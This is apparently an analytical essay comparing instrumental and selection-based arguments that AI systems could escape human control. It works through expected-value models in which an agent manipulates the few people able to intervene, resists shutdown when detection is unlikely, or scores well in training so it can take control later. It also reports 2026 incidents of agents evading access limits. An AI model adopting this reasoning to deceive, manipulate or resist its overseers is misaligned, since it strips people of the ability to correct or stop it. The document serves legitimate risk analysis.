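Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, a single-author preprint, argues that the veto itself can give an agent a reason to weaken it. If the agent's goal requires it to keep operating, any chance that people will intervene lowers how much it can expect to achieve. Write X for what it would achieve if nobody ever intervened, *v* for the probability of intervention, and *L* for the average loss when one happens. The agent can then expect

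X − *vL*.

In the shutdown example, X is 100, *v* is 20% and *L* is 100, so the agent expects 80. If it could persuade its operators to intervene half as often, it could expect 90 without damaging the off switch. Clark separates people's capacity to intervene from their propensity to do so, and an agent can reduce their propensity while leaving their capacity alone.

The agent should try only if the expected gain exceeds the expected losses. Suppose a campaign of persuasion has a 50% chance of gaining the ten points, uses up one point, and has a 2% chance of provoking a shutdown that would not otherwise have happened. That shutdown would lose the agent the 80 points it could have expected by complying. The campaign's expected value is 5 − 1 − 1.6 = 2.4 points, so the agent should try it. If the chance of provoking a shutdown were 10%, the expected value would be 5 − 1 − 8 = −4 points, and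 the agent should comply.

Getting rid of people altogether is usually a worse option on Clark's account, because people provide the agent's electricity, hardware and repairs. If losing these would take away 30 points and the threat of intervention takes away only 20, removing people would leave the agent 10 points worse off, even if it were certain to succeed and lost nothing in the attempt.

He compares this with companies and their regulators. Companies almost never try to overthrow a government, but they often lobby it or make themselves too important to shut down. An AI system might do the same, and then become less dependent on people as it grew more capable. Clark warns that his calculation covers a single decision, so it cannot rule out an agent that first weakens people's defences and removes them later.

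Even an agent that wanted people to flourish might weaken the human veto by manipulating the few people who could intervene. Killing people would defeat its goal, but manipulating these few might not. Clark assumes that about 20,000 of the world's 8.1 billion people work at the leading laboratories and their regulators. If the agent adds up everyone's welfare and counts only the harm to those it manipulates, ruining all 20,000 lives would reduce the total by about 2.5 parts in a million. This reasoning fails if the agent also counts everyone else's loss of control over their government as a harm, because the harm then grows with the whole population.

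Clark's argument assumes that the agent treats its goal as *settled*, meaning that it sees no benefit in intervention, either as information about what its goal should be or as a way of catching its mistakes. But suppose an agent values success at 100 and thinks it has a 30% chance of ruining its work by mistake. Without overseers, it can expect 70. If overseers would catch every such mistake but would also shut it down 20% of the time for other reasons, it can expect 80 by keeping them, so it would protect the veto.

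An agent that is unsure of its goal may have a similar reason. In the *off-switch game*, a mathematical model by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, the agent treats a human's decision to switch it off as evidence that continuing would have been a mistake, so it prefers to leave the switch working. Clark explains that this result weakens if the human chooses irrationally, if the agent is overconfident, or if it can get the same information another way.

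He conjectures that current training produces settled goals, but admits that the evidence is inconclusive and that developers might train systems to have a different attitude. His argument therefore shows how one kind of agent could come to oppose human control, but not that developers will build that kind.

Clark also tested whether current models can follow this reasoning. He gave eight models from different developers only the premises, including that the agent has a settled goal, and asked each model ten times what followed. Of the 79 answers he received, 76 concluded that possible intervention lowers what the agent can expect to achieve, and 60 concluded that the agent has reason to make intervention less likely or less damaging. A single AI model scored the answers without blinding. The results support the premise that a capable system could recognise the benefits of weakening a veto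 but, as Clark says, they do not show what any deployed system wants.

Clark contrasts his single agent with an account by Kulveit and colleagues, in which competition among many AI systems gradually leaves people with authority only in name. He calls the two "independent routes" to the same outcome. Clark's route doesn't need competition, but both routes end with people holding a formal veto that they no longer use effectively. An effective human veto would block both, so a forecaster should not combine them as though they were independent.

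### When competition removes oversight

In Hendrycks's story, competition weakens the human veto. A company that keeps checking systems that seem reliable falls behind one that doesn't, so overseers stop checking them. The systems that spread under these conditions then weaken the veto further, for example by persuading their owners that an off switch is a needless source of failure.

People can also come to depend on AI in their private lives. Hendrycks describes Xiaoice, a Chinese chatbot that serves some users as a digital girlfriend, and suggests that people who rely on AI systems for companionship will resist turning them off even if the systems become dangerous. A company competing for users has reason to encourage this attachment, even if nobody intends to weaken human control.

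Competition and a weak veto are therefore correlated, and a forecaster who treats them as independent will underestimate the probability of both. Suppose competitive deployment has a probability of 60% and a weak veto has a probability of 50%. If the two were independent, the probability of both would be 30%. But if the veto is weak in 75% of the futures with competition and 12.5% of those without it, a weak veto still has an overall probability of 50%, and the probability of both is 45%.

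This correlation connects the two arguments even though neither strictly needs competition among companies. Take the weak veto as the shared premise in the formula for routes, and let each route have a 40% chance of leading to catastrophe if the veto is weak. The overall risk is 32%, as before. If competition affects the risk only through the veto, the figures for the two kinds of future are as follows:

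| What the forecaster learns | Probability of a weak veto | Risk from both routes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 32% |
| Companies will compete | 75% | 48% |
| Companies will not compete | 12.5% | 8% |

News about competition therefore affects estimates of the risk from both the instrumental and selection routes. If a treaty succeeds in reducing competition, a reader who lowers only one of these estimates has missed part of the treaty's effect.

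Competition can also strengthen the veto by making agents replaceable. A wholesaler can threaten to replace its purchasing agent because other companies sell purchasing agents. The laboratory with a single grid agent has no substitute, so shutting the agent down might mean leaving the grid half finished. Clark makes the related point that employees and contractors behave better when their employers can replace them. This benefit disappears if every product on the market is equally hard to remove, or if the substitutes share the same faults.

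The kind of competition a forecaster has in mind therefore matters. A race to release products first tends to weaken oversight, while competition between products that customers can easily switch between tends to support it.

### Pauses, pledges and the White House accord

Events in 2026 give some evidence about both competition and the weakness of the human veto. In February, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

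Anthropic's new policy is direct evidence of competitive pressure, because it makes a pause depend on the position of rivals. It is weaker evidence about human control, because Anthropic could still stop its own training, though it had given itself more room to decide not to.

OpenAI's decisions later in the year suggest the opposite. In August, the company said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In September, it announced a broader pause covering its most capable models, which the Press Trust of India linked to an agent that had evaded limits on its internet access (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to Reuters, tests showed that the model did not reliably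 stay within its authorised limits (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

OpenAI paused despite having strong rivals, so competition does not always force a company to continue. The pauses also show that its staff could still stop training and withhold a product. But the staff acted after agents had got past restrictions, and a developer has more control over a model in its own laboratory than a customer has over one that runs its payments. The pauses are therefore better evidence of a working veto before release than after it.

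Also in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to match that commitment, and that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, endorsed Amodei's view. Later that month, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

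Of the three steps, Anthropic took by itself only the one that would not require it to slow down while others carried on. The other two depend on rivals and governments acting together. One would expect this if the leaders of these companies took the danger seriously but feared losing ground, though public statements are weak evidence of private motives.

On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, one-page document in which the companies agree to monitor their models during training and deployment, check that the monitoring works, and accept outside audits. The law firm notes that Trump called the approach "self-policing".

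By December the companies had agreed on some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January.

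Hendrycks called for companies and nations to cooperate closely enough to end competitive pressure. The accord shows that rivals can agree on something, but its deadlines are for monitoring and review, not for slowing development. If the companies meet those deadlines, they may detect more resistance, which counts against both arguments. But each company would still have as much reason as before to release its next model before the others.

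## Whether both arguments need long-horizon capability and alignment failure

Competition and a weak veto are conditions of the world in which an AI system operates. The two arguments may also depend on properties of the system itself, namely whether it can carry out long plans and whether its aims are the ones its developers intended.

*Long-horizon capability*, which defines a long-horizon agent, is different from having *long-term aims*, or caring about outcomes far in the future. A child who wants to be an astronaut has a long-term aim but little long-horizon capability. A builder on a two-year contract has plenty of long-horizon capability but may not care what happens to the building after the final payment.

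The instrumental argument needs both long-horizon capability and long-term aims. A system with only the aims might want power but could not keep up the effort to get it, and a system with only the capability would have no use for power once its task was done. The selection argument doesn't need long-term aims, and it needs long-horizon capability only when it is used to predict catastrophe.

### What a plan for power requires

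Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) lists what must be true of an AI system before trying to take over the world would be rational for it. The system must be able to make plans, and a plan must drive its behaviour. A language model might be able to produce an excellent plan even if it doesn't choose its own words by predicting their consequences. The system must also consider taking over, and then stick to its plan. People often fail to stick to plans, such as going to the gym every day.

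Long plans are fragile. A system with a 99% chance of completing each step of a 100-step plan will complete the whole plan only 37% of the time, unless it can notice and repair its mistakes.

The system must also care about a long enough period for the takeover to succeed and for the new power to be useful. The faster the system can act, the shorter this period can be. Suppose an agent cares only about its owner's profits over the next 12 months, and that seizing a group of data centres would double the owner's monthly profits. If the seizure takes 18 months, the agent has no reason to begin. A more capable agent that could do it in three months would gain nine months of doubled profits. Greater capability can therefore make power attractive to a system whose aims have not changed.

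Carlsmith considers the time horizon a weak point in the classic arguments. Developers want agents that can, say, make money over the next year, so they will probably build agents that care about at least the next year. This doesn't show that the agents will care about the entire future of the universe, which the classic arguments often assume.

### What task length measures

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures long-horizon capability with a *time horizon*. It gives a model tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do them. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

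*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, it estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. At the start of September, its chart still had no value for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.

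Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) estimates that the time horizon doubles roughly every four months. If that continued, a 16-hour horizon would reach 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, in a little over a year. This projection extrapolates from tasks that no longer measure the best models well.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) claims that one of the company's systems can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work, and Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. A system may therefore contribute to long tasks before it can complete them alone.

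These results undermine one reason for dismissing the instrumental argument, that AI systems lose track of what they are doing after a few minutes. They don't show that the systems have long-term aims. A 16-hour task is one that takes a person 16 hours, and a model may finish it much sooner. Someone else chooses the task, and the test ends when the model finishes. A model could do very well and, like the builder, have no preference about anything that happens afterwards. Another model could have persistent aims but do badly because it was poor at programming.

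A test for persistent aims would have to look at what a system does when its instructions change. For example, a wholesaler's managers could tell their AI purchasing agent to stop minimizing costs and reduce delivery times instead. If the agent kept trying to protect its old savings, especially where nobody was likely to notice, that would be evidence of an aim that outlasted the task. The managers could not learn this from the length of task the agent can complete.

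### Selection among systems that plan nothing

Selection could make the program that escaped from a laboratory better at spreading whether or not it had goals. So the selection argument can explain why AI systems become harder to remove even if none of them can plan more than a minute ahead.

AI systems that spread without planning would not necessarily cause a catastrophe. Biological viruses don't plan either, and they have killed enormous numbers of people without ending human control of the world, partly because people can develop vaccines and change their behaviour faster than most viruses can adapt. To disempower humanity permanently, AI systems would have to displace people from the work that gives them influence, or overpower them.

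After Carlsmith's July 2025 talk on long-term competition, an audience member raised this problem, suggesting that something simple, like a blight, might be the most efficient way to consume a galaxy's resources. Carlsmith agreed that this was possible, but thought a successful competitor would eventually need intelligence to fight other intelligent beings and solve new problems. He also warned against treating competitiveness as a single scale, because whether a shark beats a gorilla depends on whether they fight in water or on land.

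A simple system could still do great damage if a more capable one designed it. In one of AI researcher Andrew Critch's stories, automated organisations build factories that build more factories. Each factory produces five new ones a day until it runs out of resources. If none ran out, a single factory would become about 60 million in ten days. The factories need no long-term aims, but some person or system would have to do considerable planning to invent them, obtain the materials and defend the sites.

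Both arguments therefore come close to requiring long-horizon capability for catastrophe, although the selection argument allows that capability to be spread across many systems. One system might negotiate contracts while another designs machines, and neither would need to be able to take over alone.

### How easy a takeover has to be

The instrumental argument often assumes that the system is powerful. According to Carlsmith, classic analyses such as Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's rely heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over the world very easily, with a high chance of success and by many different methods.

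To see why this matters, let *B* be the value to an agent of its best peaceful option, *S* the value of a successful takeover and *F* the value of a failed one. Subtract from *S* anything the agent would dislike doing along the way. The agent should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is greater than

(*B* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*).

The values in this table are invented:

| The agent's situation | *B* | *S* | *F* | Chance of success it needs |
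|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has made the one paperclip it wanted and would like to be surer of it | 99.9 | 100 | 0 | 99.9% |
| It does well under human control | 80 | 100 | 0 | 80% |
| It does badly under human control | 10 | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| It does badly, and failure would leave it little worse off | 10 | 100 | 9 | 1% |
| It does well, and dislikes the deception a takeover would involve | 80 | 70 | 0 | No chance is high enough |

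If success is practically certain, the agents in the first four rows should all attempt a takeover. The paperclip agent, which Carlsmith takes from Bostrom, would do so to check its work again. If many methods are available, the agent in the last row may find one that doesn't involve deception, or at least not what it understands by "deception", in which case its aversion to deception would no longer prevent a takeover.

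If a takeover is difficult, the details of what the agent wants matter much more. A 1% chance of losing its only paperclip would stop the paperclip agent from trying. Developers might also be able to block the few available methods by training systems, even imprecisely, to dislike hacking or lying.

The value of success also depends on what kind of takeover is possible. A person might like to be handed a peaceful kingdom but have no interest in ruling one he first had to destroy with nuclear weapons.

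Two commenters on Carlsmith's post took different views of how much AI systems would value peaceful alternatives to takeover. One argued that an AI system could sell its labour lawfully and buy a huge number of paperclips without the cost and danger of a war, which would put the system in the second row. The other expected AI systems to place almost no value on peaceful alternatives, because their values would hardly overlap with ours. This would put them in the third or fourth row, where even a difficult takeover could be worth attempting.

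The selection argument doesn't assume that takeover is easy for any one system. Suppose 1,000 variants of a product each have a new habit that might make the variant harder to remove, and 990 of these habits fail. A planning agent with a 1% chance of success might not try. But if customers keep the ten successful variants and developers copy them, their habits spread anyway. This doesn't require any variant to estimate its chance of success, and the 990 failures don't stop the other ten from spreading.

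Those failures could, however, alert people to the problem. The selection argument therefore needs its own assumption that people will fail to reverse a long series of small losses of control. They could fail even if no AI system ever had an easy path to power. If a reader doubts the instrumental argument only because she thinks takeover would be hard, her doubt does not apply to the selection argument.

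### Whether an aligned system could be dangerous

An *alignment failure* occurs when a system has aims or dispositions that its developers did not intend and would reject. The instrumental argument supports the prediction that AI systems will escape human control only if we assume such a failure. An agent that fully shared its developers' aims, including their wish to stay in charge, would have a strong reason to keep them in control. It might still gather resources, but only in ways they would accept.

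Developers could deliberately build an agent to seize power for them. That might be catastrophic for everyone else, but people would still hold the power, and the cause would be the developers' own goals.

Selection during training also involves an alignment failure. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano describes influence-seeking patterns as one of the most important problems to expect if developers fail to solve *intent alignment*, the problem of making a system try to do what its operator wants.

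Market selection is harder to classify. Nobody intended the wholesaler's agent to delay its handover, so that habit is an alignment failure. But markets also favour traits that owners want, such as speed and low cost. If those traits alone could push people out of power, the selection argument might hold even if every AI system did what its owner wanted.

### The argument over Critch's production web

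On 31 March 2021, Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A *multipolar* scenario has several powerful actors rather than a single dominant one. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to continue whichever agents carry out its steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and someone who wanders off will usually rejoin, so the group still arrives.

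In his main story, companies adopt software that can do most of a manager's job, and those that don't fall behind. Automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, and machines replace nearly all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages. People enjoy cheap goods, but company boards can no longer tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time people are sure something is wrong, they depend on the companies and cannot stop them. The companies eventually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

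Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating instead of being bypassed. The ending stays the same because competition to produce more drives each version. He recommends giving AI systems strong preferences against human extinction, but also reducing competitive pressure and finding ways for companies to cooperate more.

Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy, another AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments. Kosoy thought the systems in the story were misaligned in the ordinary sense, because they did not serve their own users or owners. Christiano asked why a company that served its shareholders would maximise production rather than benefit them. He argued that an aligned automated chief executive could warn the board, and that if oxygen became scarce, aligned systems should work as hard to secure it as to supply their factories.

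Carl Shulman, another commenter, added that governments would have AI advisers too. Honest advisers would tell leaders that the present course would kill them, and a few powerful countries could then force companies to slow down. In his view, competition is dangerous mainly because it leads people to give poorly aligned systems too much freedom. He conceded that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, but thought they probably wouldn't.

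Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. A system that is almost perfectly aligned can still cause trouble over many decisions, just as 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero. In his account, the automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to skip them. It may warn that its decisions will then serve them less well, but they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop skipping meetings, but the boards fail to reach an agreement.

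Christiano answered that a system is a standard example of misalignment if it keeps its owners happy for now while moving further from what they really want. To this extent, he and Critch were describing the same failure in different words. Critch thought preventing it would take both better cooperation and better alignment.

They also disagreed about how much it costs to look after people. Christiano imagined someone who saves 95% of their income in an economy where the average is 99%. He estimated that this person's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate, the fall is closer to a third. Either way, the person would be thousands of times richer, so competition would only slowly disempower people who spend a little on themselves.

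Critch was more worried about the early stages. He imagined a ruthless group making its country's economy slightly more productive, and a rival country copying the group to keep up. Each step would be too small to provoke a treaty, but the steps would accumulate. Christiano asked why such a group would outcompete people who cared about human flourishing but still invested their money, and the exchange did not settle this.

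In April 2021, Christiano published a similar story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, prompted partly by Critch's. Rohin Shah, who summarised both in his AI alignment newsletter, judged that neither story would be very plausible if people solved either the alignment problem or the coordination problem.

The objections succeed against a version of Critch's story in which every company and government has honest, capable AI advisers that serve its leaders' real interests, because many people would then have to knowingly accept their own ruin. But the objections don't show that good alignment would make competition safe. Another commenter pointed out that even today's companies mainly try to raise their share price, which is different from benefiting shareholders. A company can make its owners richer while polluting the air they breathe, and an AI system that perfectly served the company's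 stated purpose could do the same.

### How good values could lose

In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith goes further and supposes that developers can give AI systems any values they like at no extra cost. He expects human workers to be uncompetitive in almost every job by then, but that alone would not mean that human values lose out. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, but the work serves the parents' values. AI systems might work for people in the same way.

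Some competition makes everyone worse off, as when two countries each build expensive arsenals only because the other does. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about these cases because all sides would benefit from an agreement.

He is more worried that some values may give agents a competitive advantage. The *strategy-stealing assumption*, a term he takes from Christiano, is that agents with good values have no inherent disadvantage, because they can copy any strategy that works for their rivals. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happiness can gather resources the same way as someone who wants to fill it with paperclips. The two need to behave differently only at the end, when they use those resources.

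The assumption could fail against what Carlsmith calls "locust-like" values. An agent with these values wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, so it might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Agents that wanted to use the galaxy for anything else couldn't copy this strategy without losing the galaxy, and they couldn't offer the locust-like agent anything it wanted in a treaty.

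Good values might have other disadvantages too. Agents with good values may refuse to lie or steal, have to protect fragile human bodies, and spend time thinking about whether they are doing the right thing.

A small disadvantage matters more the longer the competition lasts. Suppose locust-like agents and their rivals start with equal resources, and the locusts' resources grow by an extra 1% in each round. After 100 rounds the locusts have 2.7 times as much as their rivals, and after 1,000 rounds about 21,000 times as much. This might not happen if territory is easier to defend than to take. One commenter on the talk thought there was about an 80% chance that defence would have the advantage in space, and so estimated that leaving the locusts alone would lose only about 20% of the future's value.

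Carlsmith's scenario needs an explanation of where the locust-like values come from. If AI systems drift towards them against their developers' wishes, the cause is an alignment failure. If some people hold such values and build systems that share them, alignment has not failed, but other people could still lose. The talk supports the claim that selection could be catastrophic without an alignment failure. It is weaker evidence about the next few decades, because Carlsmith is discussing the very long term.

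Preventing this outcome might mean forbidding people to create locust-like agents and limiting growth or military power. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably need a good deal of such control, but it frightens him because whoever exercised it might become tyrannical or stop all progress.

### Four conditions compared

Suppose there is a 50% chance of alignment failure. If it happens, the instrumental and selection routes each have an independent 40% chance of leading to catastrophe. If it doesn't, the instrumental route is impossible and the selection route has a 10% chance. The overall risk is then 37%, and it would fall to 10% if developers solved alignment or rise to 64% if they failed. News about alignment therefore changes the estimate for both routes, even though only the instrumental one requires alignment failure.

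The table compares the conditions each argument needs to predict catastrophe, using the market version of the selection argument. Long-horizon agents take up two rows because an agent can be capable of pursuing long-horizon goals without having such goals. "Required" means the prediction fails if the condition is false.

| Condition | Instrumental argument | Selection argument |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive deployment | Raises the probability | Required |
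| Weak human veto | Required | Required |
| Long-horizon agents: capability | Required | Required, but many systems can supply it together |
| Long-horizon agents: long-term aims | Required | Not required |
| Alignment failure | Required | Raises the probability |

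## Where one argument relies on the other

Besides needing certain facts about the world or AI systems to be true, one argument can borrow a step of reasoning from the other. An objection to that step then damages both. Hendrycks partly relies on instrumental reasoning to explain why selection would favour power-seeking. In the other direction, Boudry suspects that the instrumental argument owes its appeal to the example of evolved animals.

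### Why selection would favour power

Hendrycks repeats the instrumental argument in his story of a future that goes badly. He predicts that the most successful AI agents will seek power because they can use it to achieve their goals, and that many will protect themselves because they can achieve their goals only if they keep functioning.

He relies less on goals when he argues the case in detail. He compares two systems, one easy to deactivate and one hard, and the comparison holds whatever goals they have. He cites Omohundro here, but his argument doesn't depend on Omohundro's explanation.

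He explains power-seeking in two ways. An agent with more influence and resources will be better at accomplishing its creator's goals, so more people will adopt it. An agent can also use its influence to get its user to keep it or other people to adopt it.

The explanation from the creator's goals relies on the claim that power helps achieve a wide range of goals, which Thorstad calls Goal Realization, but not on any claim about what agents want. Suppose one purchasing agent asks for authority over payments and warehouse bookings and saves its owner 12%, while another works with the authority it has and saves 9%. Customers prefer the first, developers copy it, and the habit of asking for authority spreads. The agent may have reasoned that authority would be useful, or it may have picked up the habit from examples of ambitious managers in its training data, but customers see only the savings.

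Many objections to the instrumental argument therefore don't apply to this version of the selection argument. Gallow gives the example of not trying to become a billionaire, and Thorstad of not robbing banks, but these examples concern whether agents pursue power that would help them. Hendrycks's argument needs only the claim that power would help them. This is the least disputed part of instrumental convergence, and because few people doubt it, sharing it does little to make the two arguments dependent.

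The claim is more doubtful in Hendrycks's setting, where each system has many rivals. Tarsney found instrumental convergence less useful for predicting the behaviour of systems with many strong rivals. If ten purchasing agents all try to reserve the same warehouses, they may drive up the price without gaining any advantage over one another. Selection might then favour an agent that reserves only what it needs.

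### What survives without the borrowed step

In an appendix, Hendrycks says that selfishness, in his sense of spreading one's own information, does not entail power-seeking or self-preservation. His examples include sharing power with helpers, dying for relatives, and elephants evolving to become smaller and less powerful where there are no predators.

This is hard to reconcile with his statement elsewhere that an AI system that does not preserve itself is "by definition" less likely to propagate. Software often spreads through replacement, so resisting removal can protect each copy of an agent but harm the product line. Suppose a purchasing agent has 1,000 customers, and 200 of them consider switching to a rival each year. If the agent is easy to remove, 100 of those 200 leave. If it resists removal, only 50 of them leave, but it also obstructs its developer's upgrades, and 80 other customers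 leave in frustration. The resistant product loses 130 customers, compared with 100 for the easily removed one.

Self-preservation and power-seeking can therefore raise fitness, but whether they do depends on the circumstances. Hendrycks's case contains several predictions, which rely on the instrumental argument to different degrees:

| Prediction | Why selection might favour it | What it borrows from the instrumental argument |
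|---|---|---|
| Systems become hard to remove | Customers keep what they cannot easily replace | Nothing |
| Systems gain influence over their users | Users renew and recommend them | Nothing |
| Systems gather money and authority more generally | Resources help them do their work, so more people adopt them | Power helps achieve a wide range of goals |
| Systems deliberately outmanoeuvre people | Those that foresee attempts to stop them are more likely to survive | Systems have goals, see people as an obstacle and find resistance worthwhile |

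The first two predictions are enough for Hendrycks's gradual story, in which people come to depend on systems they can no longer remove. His more dramatic story requires the last prediction. In his summary of the paper, he writes that most people have no particular desire to harm gorillas, but put them at risk of extinction by pursuing human goals. That comparison is about the side effects of pursuing goals, so it would apply equally to a superintelligence that did not arise through selection.

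Someone who rejects the instrumental argument because she doubts that AI systems will have goals can therefore accept much of the gradual story. But she has little reason to accept the story of deliberate resistance unless she thinks selection will produce goals.

### Whether the instrumental argument projects evolution onto machines

Boudry, who raised the domestication objection with Friederich, criticises the instrumental argument in an essay for Human Progress. He grants that it does not appeal to natural selection and needs only "a thin layer of means–end reasoning", but he objects that it relies on an ambiguity in the word "goal".

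Evolution gave animals goals that persist from one situation to the next, and staying alive is central to those goals because animals usually have to survive to reproduce. Until recently, every goal-directed agent we knew of was a product of evolution. Boudry thinks this tempts us to assume that digital agents will have similar goals, including self-preservation.

He gives the example of a chess program, which in a loose sense wants to win. No chess program resists being switched off when it is about to deliver checkmate, because its goal is confined to one game or even one move. Omohundro's chess robot is different because its goal extends to playing future games.

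The best reply is that the step from having a goal to needing to survive requires no premise about evolution. In the theorem by Turner and colleagues, the agent has no ancestors and its rewards can be arbitrary, but most rearrangements of those rewards still favour avoiding shutdown.

The premise that AI systems will have lasting goals is more vulnerable. Humans and other animals are our most familiar examples of agents that pursue aims for years through changing circumstances, and without those examples the premise loses some of its support. Commercial demand still supports it, since companies want agents that can work towards a target for months.

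Boudry answers that developers should make such goals conditional, so that an agent pursues them only while it is running and always subject to further instructions. How well this works depends on what the condition means. Suppose an agent saves its owner $1,000 each day it runs. If it values the total, 60 days are worth twice as much to it as 30, so it has a reason to keep running even though its goal applies only while it runs. An agent that cares only about today's savings has no such reason.

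He also suggests a rule that sets an agent's reward to zero if it resists shutdown. If the agent's own goal includes the rule, resisting is never worthwhile. But the agent may still gain by resisting if developers can apply the penalty only when they notice. In the earlier shutdown example, with a 5% chance of detection, resisting is worth about 88, compared with 80 for complying.

Boudry says it would be foolish to design an AI system that resists its own maker. This is good advice, but we can use it to predict what AI systems will be like only if developers can reliably give them the intended goals.

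### What projection would do to the evidence

Explaining why people find an argument convincing may show that their conviction is weaker evidence for its conclusion than they thought, but it does not show that the conclusion is false.

In the earlier example, an argument looked convincing for 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones, giving it a likelihood ratio of 3. Suppose that readers who project animal motives onto machines find it convincing for 70% of true claims and 40% of false ones. For these readers, its likelihood ratio is only 1.75, so it raises a 10% probability to 16% instead of 25%.

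The same habit could make the selection argument seem stronger than it is. A reader who readily imagines machines as animals may find both arguments plausible for that reason. Listing the arguments' premises would not reveal this dependence, because the bias is in the reader.

Boudry accepts that AI systems would come to protect themselves after enough rounds of blind selection, but he thinks that without it there is no reason to expect the lasting goals that would lead to self-preservation. If he is right, the instrumental argument depends on the selection argument. Refuting the selection argument would then remove the main reason to expect lasting goals, though much of the selection argument would survive if the instrumental argument were refuted. The dependence is weaker if companies create such goals for commercial reasons or training creates them by accident.

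### How training could combine the two arguments

Christiano's *What failure looks like* explains how training might produce lasting goals that nobody designed. Training tries out a huge number of *policies*, which are ways of choosing what to do, and refines those that perform well. A policy that seeks influence has a reason to perform well, because developers give more influence to systems that do.

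Four years later, a reader objected that this sounded circular, and asked why a policy's interest in influence would matter if training rewards the policy for its score. Christiano replied with the example of a competent policy that wants paperclips in the very long run. It could reason that scoring well now would help it get them, and so score well. Training might then select it. Although training responds only to the score, the policy scores well because it wants paperclips.

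The full process has five steps:

1. Training happens to produce a policy with an aim that nobody intended.
2. The policy works out that a good score will bring it influence, which will serve its aim.
3. It scores well, and training strengthens it.
4. Developers deploy it, and it behaves well while good behaviour is the best way to gain influence.
5. Once people could no longer recover from a widespread failure of automated systems, it may gain more by taking control.

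The selection argument describes the third step, and the instrumental argument describes the reasoning before and after it, so both describe stages of one route.

In 2019, another commenter, John Maxwell, raised a different problem. He pointed to a program that learned to collect bonuses in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race. If performing well is the best way to gain influence, he asked, why didn't the program finish the race so that its developers would trust it and leave it running?

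Christiano answered that he worried mainly about influence-seeking that arises inside a system "by virtue of selection within that process", and partly by chance. He worried less about a process that begins with "specify a goal" and continues with "getting influence is the best way to achieve that goal".

In this answer he seems to favour selection over instrumental reasoning, yet the paperclip policy in his later example reasons from a goal. The two comments are consistent if his point is about where the goal came from. No developer specified paperclips. Selection explains why a system with that goal exists, and instrumental reasoning explains how the system behaves. A simpler pattern might increase its own influence without reasoning about anything, but then selection alone would explain it.

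Hendrycks combines the two arguments in another way, suggesting that AI systems able to edit their own code might change their values. He expects those that value their own fitness above everything else to outcompete the rest. Selection would then give these systems the final goal of spreading as widely as possible. Survival and power would be means to that goal, and a system would have reason to give up either one if that helped it spread.

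### How often training would produce influence-seekers

Christiano says he does not know how often training would find influence-seeking policies. One reason for worry is that many different goals could lead a policy to seek influence, while the goal developers intend is a narrower target.

Suppose training selects from 1,000 policies. Thirty seek influence and perform well, ten pursue the intended goal and perform equally well, and 960 perform badly. Training removes the 960, so three-quarters of the remaining policies seek influence. But selection has not favoured influence-seekers over the policies that developers want. The three-to-one ratio between them existed before selection and came from counting goals.

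Christiano's selection argument also borrows the instrumental argument's claim that many goals lead to influence-seeking. Thorstad's objection to the power-seeking theorems applies to this claim, because even if many goals do, training may be unlikely to produce one of them. Christiano partly recognises this problem, noting that training improves policies gradually, so it may arrive at one that does roughly what developers want before any policy is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. But he adds that if that policy still understands its goal imperfectly, a little more influence-seeking might later improve its score as much as a better understanding would.

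Selection might also work against influence-seekers. The researcher Jan Kulveit suggested in a comment that they may need more computation than straightforward policies, so developers could partly suppress them by rewarding efficiency. If this made them 1% less fit in each round, the ratio of 30 to 10 would fall to about 11 to 10 after 100 rounds and 1.5 to 10 after 300.

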